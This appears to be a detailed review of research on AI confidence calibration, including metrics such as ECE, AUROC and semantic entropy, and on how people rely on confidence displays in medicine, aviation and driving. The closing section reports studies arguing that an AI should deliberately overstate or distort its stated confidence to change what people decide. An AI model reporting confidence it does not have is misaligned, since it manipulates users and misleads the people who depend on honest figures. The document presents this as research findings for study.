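According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the benefit of AI assistance depends on the joint value of what the person and the AI know, not on the AI's information alone. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers evidence for this. AI models with more information that people were not already using brought larger improvements over people working alone.

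A score can also rise without users getting better at spotting errors. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. If most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise such a score.

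### The most a display could achieve

If accuracy does not change, the display may have failed, or there may have been nothing to gain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to tell which in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They also object to judging reliance by outcomes alone. A doctor who accepts a report that is very probably right has made a sensible decision, even if the report turns out to be wrong, but the usual definition counts this as overreliance.

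Their method compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer. This ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case and chooses the better one. The comparison uses four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better on average.
- R, the benchmark, is the ideal user's score.
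- B is the participants' actual score.
- Rₘ is what the ideal user would score if they had to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the participants did.

The most that combining person and AI could add is R − R₀. The participants' shortfall then splits into two parts:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀), from following the AI too often or too rarely
- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀), from following it in the wrong cases

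In the example, users and the AI are each right on 70 films, so R₀ is 70. They disagree on 40. Suppose an ideal user could use the films themselves to sort these disagreements into two groups of 20, with the AI right on 15 in the first group and only 5 in the second. Following the AI in the first group and rejecting its answers in the second gives 30 correct answers. Adding the 50 films on which both were right brings R to 80. Display A's score of 74 is a gain of 4 over R₀, or four tenths of the possible gain of 10.

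Without an explanation, users followed the AI in 24 disagreements and got 72 films right, eight fewer than an ideal user would. An ideal user who had to follow the AI 24 times would get 78 right, so these users lost two correct answers by following it too often and six by following it on the wrong films. With display A, users followed the AI only eight times and scored 74, the same as an ideal user limited to eight. Their whole loss therefore came from following it too rarely. Learning that the AI is right as often as they are would help these users more than further help with individual films.

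Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from an American law school admission test with AI advice. The original researchers had suggested that explanations failed to help because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no display could be expected to make the pair much better than the AI alone.

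Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, extended the approach to the explanation itself. They proved that an explanation computed only from the case data and the AI's prediction cannot improve the ideal user's score, because that user already uses all the information in the data. Such an explanation can help only people who have missed some of that information. Researchers can estimate how much people miss by first collecting decisions made without the explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points.

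For the hotel reviews, where people did badly without help, heat maps over the words raised accuracy by 10 points compared with showing the prediction alone. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points, and the margins of error overlapped. Without that comparison, researchers might have credited the whole gain to which words were highlighted.

The proof does not cover every epistemic explanation. An explanation that adds new information, such as a blood test result, can raise the benchmark itself. The ideal user also knows from the outset how often each kind of report is right, which real users have to learn. The benchmark can also be hard to estimate. If every case is unique, as with free text, a program can memorise the right answers and make the benchmark look perfect. Researchers reduce this risk by grouping similar cases and testing the result on cases they held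 back.

### Common faults in study design

Asking people for a first answer makes the measures possible but changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no such step, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. In a third experiment reanalysed by Guo, Wu and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who first made their own prediction relied on the AI at a rate closer to the ideal. A display tested this way may do worse in a hospital where doctors see the AI's report before they look at the film.

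Participants usually have little at stake. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a correct answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, on top of a $3 base payment. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents per correct answer. With such small sums at stake, people may study an explanation less carefully than they would if a patient's treatment depended on it.

Researchers often raise the AI's error rate to observe enough errors. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews on which it was right half the time. Zhang and colleagues' sampling cut their model's accuracy from 84% to 75%. Raising the error rate can reverse a study's conclusion. If users in the 100-film example followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, but the AI were right on 90 films, they would get 84 right without an explanation, 78 with display A and about 87 with display B. Display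 A, which helped most in the original example, would now give the worst result. This calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI in the same way, but Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI.

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers rather than experts. Seven studies used a simulated AI. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were deliberately wrong. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, but none of the uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too hard. A doctor could interpret the same displays using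 medical knowledge that these participants lacked.

The feedback participants get is another difference from real use. Zhang and colleagues' participants practised on 20 cases with the correct answers, then learned after each of the 40 test cases whether they and the AI had been right. People can learn from such feedback where an AI tends to fail, whatever the display shows them. A doctor in an emergency department, however, may never hear whether a patient had pneumonia.

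## Estimating confidence in a single result

Developers can check the X-ray system's 82% against known diagnoses before any doctor sees it. A figure that fails this check will mislead even a doctor who uses it sensibly. The check does not measure how people respond to confidence figures.

### Classifier probabilities and temperature scaling

An image classifier produces a raw score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

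pₖ = e^(zₖ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The system reports the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If pneumonia scores 3 and clear lungs score 0, the confidence in pneumonia is 95%.

The formula does not ensure that a system reporting 95% confidence is right 95% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer network at classifying photographs into 100 categories. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Training penalises a network for giving the correct answer a low probability. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the penalty further by making its probabilities more extreme, and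 these then overstate its accuracy on new cases.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the scores of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. To find T, developers run the system on a calibration set of labelled cases that it did not train on, and choose the value that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall. The highest score stays the highest, so accuracy does not change. With only two possible answers, the ranking of cases by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling cannot improve discrimination.

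Scaling with a small calibration set can make confidence estimates worse. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that if the system happens to get every calibration case right, the best-fitting T shrinks towards zero and pushes confidence towards 100%. One remedy it describes is to keep T at or above 1, so that scaling can never raise confidence.

The correction also depends on new cases resembling the calibration set. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which both accuracy and calibration worsened when the data changed. The X-ray system's 82% may therefore be too high for a bedside film, and a reader couldn't tell this from the number alone.

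### Expected calibration error

To check calibration, developers group outputs by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is the calculation for 200 outputs:

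| Outputs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Share of outputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 60 | 80% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.11, so confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. The gap is wider in the most dangerous group, the outputs at 95% confidence, where one in five is wrong instead of the one in 20 a user would expect.

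ECE also depends on how developers group the outputs. Suppose a system assigns 60% confidence to half its outputs and 80% to the other half, but is right on 80% of the first half and 60% of the second. It is right more often when it is less confident, and with each half as its own group, its ECE is 0.20. If a developer puts all the outputs in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 70% and the ECE is zero.

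### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose system A assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 outputs, and 70 are right. System B assigns 90% to 50 outputs, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 are right. Both systems have an accuracy of 70% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If a user has time to check only 50 outputs, system A's scores don't help in choosing which ones, so the user would find 15 of the 30 errors on average. With system B, the user can check the 50 outputs marked 50% and find 25 of the 30 errors.

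A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. System A scores 0.5 and system B scores 0.74.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. System A scores 0.21 and system B scores 0.17. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports ECE but does not use it to choose between methods, because a system can reach an ECE of zero by giving its average accuracy as the confidence for every output.

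Confidence can also discriminate well while being badly calibrated. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On the 87 problems that qualified for the analysis, it gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved nine, or 10%. The ECE was 0.51, yet the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and 7% of the rest. With only nine solutions, these figures are rough, but they suggest that a mathematician could use the model's confidence to decide which problems to try first, though not to predict how many it would solve.

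### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. When the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter works like a classifier's confidence.

For a longer answer, developers can multiply the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.41. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so developers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.74 here. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes this measure among its confidence signals.

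The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of its exact wording, which can differ from the probability of the claim. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among these wordings, so each can have a low probability even if the model would never name another city.

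Written reasoning creates the opposite problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering questions that combine facts from several paragraphs. The reasoning usually settled the answer before the model wrote it, so the answer's tokens were highly probable whether or not the answer was right. These probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, but their AUROC of 0.72 was the highest of the methods compared, so they still carried useful information that recalibration might recover.

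### Asking the model how confident it is

A developer can ask a language model to give a probability along with its answer. This works with any model, even one whose token probabilities the developer can't access. But the stated probability is generated text, and it may not reflect the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

Recent models differ greatly in how well they estimate their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some questions were almost impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105, but five models did worse than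 random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst at 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) reports a test in which models answered 41 financial questions, three times each, from a folder of documents. GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%, and 98.5% on average, but only 83% were right. A user could not have told from these confidence figures which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 did better. Its answers with confidence of 90% or above averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 95% of the time, while those in the 80s were right 65% of the time. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, accuracy in the 90%-or-above group fell to 89%, while average confidence hardly changed. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy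 are probably smaller.

On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not help readers judge whether its answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging the age of an answer's author. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high figure mainly reflected which model had produced it.

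Models can also express confidence in words such as "probably" or "I think". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined whether a model uses each phrase consistently for the same level of confidence. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated the model's underlying confidence in each sentence by sampling further answers and taking the share that did not contradict it, then averaged these estimates for each phrase.

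For GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set, but by 26 points on other sets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by only 12 points on other sets, partly because its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan compared phrases with the model's consistency, not its accuracy, so a phrase with a stable meaning could still accompany wrong answers.

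Yeh and colleagues instead correct the wording after the model has answered. Their method estimates how confident an answer sounds and adjusts that estimate to match observed accuracy. It then looks up hedging phrases that fit the adjusted level and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On five open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the method reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kind of questions used to fit it. Language models judged how confident the phrases sounded, and human readers may interpret them differently.

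### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, there is more reason to believe that answer than if its answers vary widely.

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested, measures this scatter in meaning:

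1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten.
2. Group answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
3. Let p be the share of answers in each group, and calculate −Σ p log₂ p over the groups.

One of the questions was which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If seven out of ten answers named G12C and three named G12D, the entropy would be 0.88 bits. An even split would give 1 bit, and ten answers with the same meaning would give zero.

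Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from token probabilities without grouping. The models tested, such as LLaMA 2 and Falcon, are now old. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception.

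This weakness is serious in newer tests. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced false answers. Semantic entropy is then zero, which looks like complete certainty. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, little better than chance.

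The grouping caused part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose wording scored as similar enough, which put nearly all of them together when the answers were summaries of financial texts. Using the degree of similarity instead raised GPT-5.4's AUROC on those summaries from 0.49 to 0.75. Grouping can also be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

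A simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group. Developers can treat this share as a probability and test its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it was well calibrated for many language models that had only learned to predict text. If such a model gave one meaning 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time, making that meaning less probable would have reduced its training error, so training tends to remove the gap. Further training with reinforcement learning to follow instructions and step-by-step reasoning each broke this calibration. Most products rely on models with that further training, so seven matching answers out of ten do not mean a 70% chance of being right.

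### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers in place of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. Suppose the X-ray system chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and clear lungs, and the hospital wants sets that contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. In the simplest version, developers:

1. Run the system on 99 films with known diagnoses that it did not train on.
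2. Give each film a score of 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct diagnosis, so that a high score means a bad miss.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new film, list every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%.

A film with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 28% for heart failure and 12% for clear lungs gets the set {pneumonia, heart failure}. With n calibration films, the threshold is the score in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

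The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new film's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. The argument does not require the system's probabilities to be calibrated. A poor system can meet the guarantee, but its sets will often list all three diagnoses.

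The 90% is an average over patients and possible calibration sets, not the probability that a particular patient's set contains the correct diagnosis. For example, 80 of 100 patients might have clear films. If 76 of their sets contain the correct diagnosis but only 14 of the other 20 patients' sets do, the total is still 90. Coverage, like calibration, can also differ between groups of patients. A set can contain only one diagnosis even when the system is uncertain. Probabilities of 55%, 24% and 21% would leave only pneumonia in the set.

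The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the calibration cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to set a confidence threshold below which a model declines to answer. When the threshold was set on one multiple-choice test and applied to another, one model answered 28.8% of the questions and two others answered none. The first model answered 69.5% when the threshold was set on the second test itself. The change of test made these models too cautious, but in other cases it could let through too many errors.

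### Noise in the case and gaps in the model's knowledge

A confidence of 50% can call for different responses depending on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric (from the case itself) or epistemic (from the model's lack of knowledge). One way to tell them apart is to train several copies of a model on different samples of the data and see whether they disagree.

Suppose four copies of the X-ray system each give one patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. For a second patient, two copies give 95% and two give 5%. The average is 50% for both patients, which has an entropy of 1 bit. For the first patient, each copy's prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty appears to come from the film. For the second, the entropy of the copies' predictions averages 0.29 bits, and the remaining 0.71 bits come from their disagreement.

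The first patient's doctor needs new information, such as a blood test or a CT scan, because another system trained on similar films would probably be just as unsure. For the second patient, a radiologist may be able to settle the question from the same film, and the doctor should give the system's answer little weight until a radiologist has read it. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding feature attributions and counterfactuals when epistemic uncertainty is high, because they explain a model that had too little data about such cases.

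The split is only an estimate. If none of the copies were trained on bedside films, they may all make the same mistake and agree at 95%. What counts as noise also depends on the system's inputs. Two diseases that look identical on a film may be easy to distinguish once the system also receives blood test results.

### Does training for confidence carry over?

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. A confident guess then costs no more than an admission of doubt. Damani and colleagues changed the reward to

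reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. They also proved that the model cannot gain by choosing an answer it is sure is wrong and stating 0%.

On questions like those used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03 with the new reward and 0.37 with the ordinary one, while accuracy was almost the same. On six other question sets, its ECE with the new reward was 0.21, which was much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but seven times its ECE on familiar questions.

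Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on their own consistency. They sampled repeated answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct. The models then learned to state that accuracy. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on general knowledge, school mathematics and trivia:

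| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (trained) | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Discrimination improved on all three new subjects, but calibration got worse on misconceptions. A model may repeat a misconception every time, so training based on agreement could teach it to be confident in these answers. Learning to state their confidence did not make models better at picking which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and learning to pick did not make them better at stating their confidence. Training on both tasks together gave better results on new subjects than training on only one.

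Other results also show limited transfer. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on whether a model's answers were correct lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tests histogram binning, which replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. On a broad set of exam questions, binning fitted on similar questions cut the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.233 to 0.137. Binning fitted on PopQA, a set of factual questions, raised the score to 0.439. A hospital that buys a system with calibrated confidence should therefore check the confidence figures on its own patients, and separately on bedside films.

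## Showing confidence from automated systems and classifiers

Engineers began showing people a machine's confidence long before modern AI, mostly through alarms. Pilots and plant operators often act on a machine's reports while busy with something else, so researchers study both how people divide their attention and whether they follow good advice.

### Alarms that signal likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off. Missing a fire usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so designers tend to set alarms to go off at weak signs of trouble. Operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Operators who can check each alarm may instead check every one and neglect their other work.

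A likelihood alarm has at least one more level than an on/off alarm. Suppose an X-ray system flags 40 films a day for urgent reading, and 20 of them show pneumonia. If all the flags are the same, each has a 50% chance of being right. The system could instead put a red flag on 15 films, of which 14 show pneumonia, and an amber flag on the other 25, of which six do. It would find the same number of cases, but a busy radiologist could read the films most likely to show pneumonia first.

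Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested the idea on people doing a tracking task while monitoring four numbers for a "signal". They concluded that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the load. But only four people took part, and the benefit appeared only when the workload was high. Later tests gave conflicting results. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one for detecting conflicts between aircraft.

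One possible reason for the disagreement is that designers have given people different kinds of probability. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, distinguish three:

- Overall success likelihood = correct alerts and correct silences ÷ all cases
- Predictive values = correct alerts ÷ all alerts, and correct silences ÷ all silences
- Hit rate and correct rejection rate = correct alerts ÷ all real threats, and correct silences ÷ all harmless cases

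A detector's hit rate and correct rejection rate are easy to misread. Du and colleagues give the example of a baggage scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of threats and raises none for 95% of harmless bags. If one bag in 100 contains a threat, 10,000 bags include 100 threats, which set off 95 alarms, and 9,900 harmless bags, which set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. A guard who knows only the two 95% figures may well believe an alarm is almost certainly right.

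Du and colleagues compared the three kinds of probability by having 60 students keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an automated detector searched drone images for people. The students could not see both tasks at once, so they lost points on the tracking task when they checked the images. Each student used both a less reliable and a more reliable detector, but saw only one kind of probability.

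| | Overall success | Predictive values | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown, less reliable detector | 74% | 54% and 92% | 87% and 69% |
| Silences accepted unchecked, less reliable detector | 47% | 84% | 38% |
| Silences accepted unchecked, more reliable detector | 80% | 91% | 60% |
| Combined score out of 15, less reliable detector | 10.6 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Combined score out of 15, more reliable detector | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

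Students who saw hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. They detected threats about as well, but lost points on tracking because they checked the images more often. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

Du and colleagues treat the predictive value of a detector's silences as the ideal rate at which to accept them, which is about 92% for the less reliable detector. This is doubtful, because if all silences look alike, checking is worth the time either for every one or for none. The combined scores are better evidence, and they support the practical advice not to show hit and correct rejection rates alone. Makers of medical tests often quote these rates, under the names sensitivity and specificity.

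### Pilots and drivers

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested showing users a system's confidence as it changed during a task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, which stays the same from case to case, while the other half also saw its continually updated confidence.

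Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is stronger evidence than most later classifier studies offer, because the participants were experts doing a realistic task and the outcome was whether they kept control of the aircraft. They could also watch how the aircraft responded, so low confidence from the aid gave them a reason to look for other evidence that they could see.

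In another icing experiment, Sarter and colleagues compared displays that described the situation with displays that gave the pilot commands. Both helped when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the display gave commands. A confidence figure may therefore matter most beside a command, where the user has less information to help them notice a mistake.

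Driving studies usually test confidence displays in an automated car that suddenly needs its driver to take over. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed some drivers a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the display.

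*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) used finer levels of uncertainty. Thirty-four people did a visual search task in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph through changing fog. For one group, the dashboard showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The car then came upon a stopped vehicle and signalled the driver to take over, leaving seven seconds to respond.

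At their closest, drivers with the heartbeat display were on average 2.8 seconds from a collision, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it. They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s² compared with 2.5 m/s². These are fairly large effects, 0.77 and 0.96 standard deviations. Both groups took over from the car about equally fast, so the benefit probably came from knowing the traffic situation better beforehand. Only drivers with the display trusted the car less as the fog thickened, although both groups could see the fog.

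However, drivers with the display reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, and they spent about 12% of the time before the takeover looking at it. The study's design also favoured the display, because the car's only failure came when uncertainty was highest. On real roads, most spells of high uncertainty would end without a failure, and drivers might learn to ignore the heartbeat as operators ignore false alarms.

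Displays can have opposite effects on trust and still help people drive safely. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) contrasts a face display, which raised trust, with abstract bars tested by Helldin and colleagues, which lowered trust but led drivers to take control sooner.

In an experiment in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), an automated vehicle showed pedestrians its confidence as a percentage. Pedestrians trusted the vehicle more when it displayed its confidence, and also when its confidence was high. Both effects were large, with partial eta squared (a measure of how much of the variation an effect accounts for) of 0.36 and 0.31. But there was no detectable interaction between the two, so the display may have raised trust about as much when confidence was low as when it was high. A display meant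 to calibrate trust should lower it when confidence is low. In interviews, some pedestrians did say that low figures, such as 20%, made them doubt the vehicle, while others took any display of uncertainty as a sign of honesty.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Classifiers often show confidence figures that are too high, and sometimes too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether users notice. They asked 126 people to say which of three cities a photograph showed, before and after seeing the AI's suggestion and its confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

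| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy after advice (percentage points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Users who noticed that confidence was too low or too high | 29% | – | 26% |

Users lost roughly 40% of the benefit of the advice when the displayed confidence was off by ten percentage points in either direction. Overstated confidence led them to follow more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. Most users in both groups thought the confidence was about right, and they trusted the AI as much as users in the 70% group did. Developers therefore can't count on user complaints to reveal a miscalibrated display.

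Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, who learned during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and received feedback on their answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they became less willing to believe its predictions, even though the AI was still right 70% of the time. With the overconfident AI, average trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4. People followed less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its correct advice, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

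Warning users that the confidence figures are too high seems to damage their trust in the answers as well. Correcting the figures before showing them, for example by temperature scaling, avoids this problem. Users also don't have to subtract ten points themselves.

### Does calibration change what people do?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the same neural network. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

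Calibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Yet people did not act more in line with the calibrated figures than with the uncalibrated ones, and their trust ratings did not differ.

This result does not fully rule out an effect of calibration on action. Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings. That correlation would have been the same even if inflated forecasts had made everyone one point more inclined to cancel. Li and colleagues counted how often people adopted the advice, so they could detect such a shift.

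Nizri and colleagues also tried a correction based on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make choices under risk. On this theory, people act as though high probabilities were lower than they are and low ones higher. A stated probability p carries the weight

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ describes how strong the distortion is. With γ = 0.71, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 90% has the weight of about 79%, and a stated 10% that of about 17%. The correction reverses the formula. To give a forecast the weight of 80%, for example, a display would have to show about 91%.

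In both experiments, figures that were first calibrated and then corrected in this way correlated significantly more strongly with people's actions than figures that were only calibrated. Trust ratings again did not change. However, the correction pushes figures towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread can raise a correlation by making the differences between cases easier to see. A higher correlation also does not mean that people made better decisions.

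### Overstating confidence on purpose

The corrected figures are no longer calibrated, but Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that this can be an advantage. They used data from thousands of interactions to model how people take up AI advice, then used that model to work out how the AI should alter its stated confidence. In four tasks with images, text and tables, involving hundreds of people, overstating the AI's confidence made people's final answers more accurate and increased their confidence in those answers.

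Overstating an AI's confidence can improve accuracy when people give advice too little weight. Suppose an AI is right in 70% of a group of cases and displays 70% confidence. A user who is right in only 60% of these cases would do better to follow the AI, but ignores any advice with less than 80% confidence. If the display shows 80% instead, the user follows the advice and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. But the same display lowers accuracy to 70% for an expert who has the same habit and is right in 75% of these cases.

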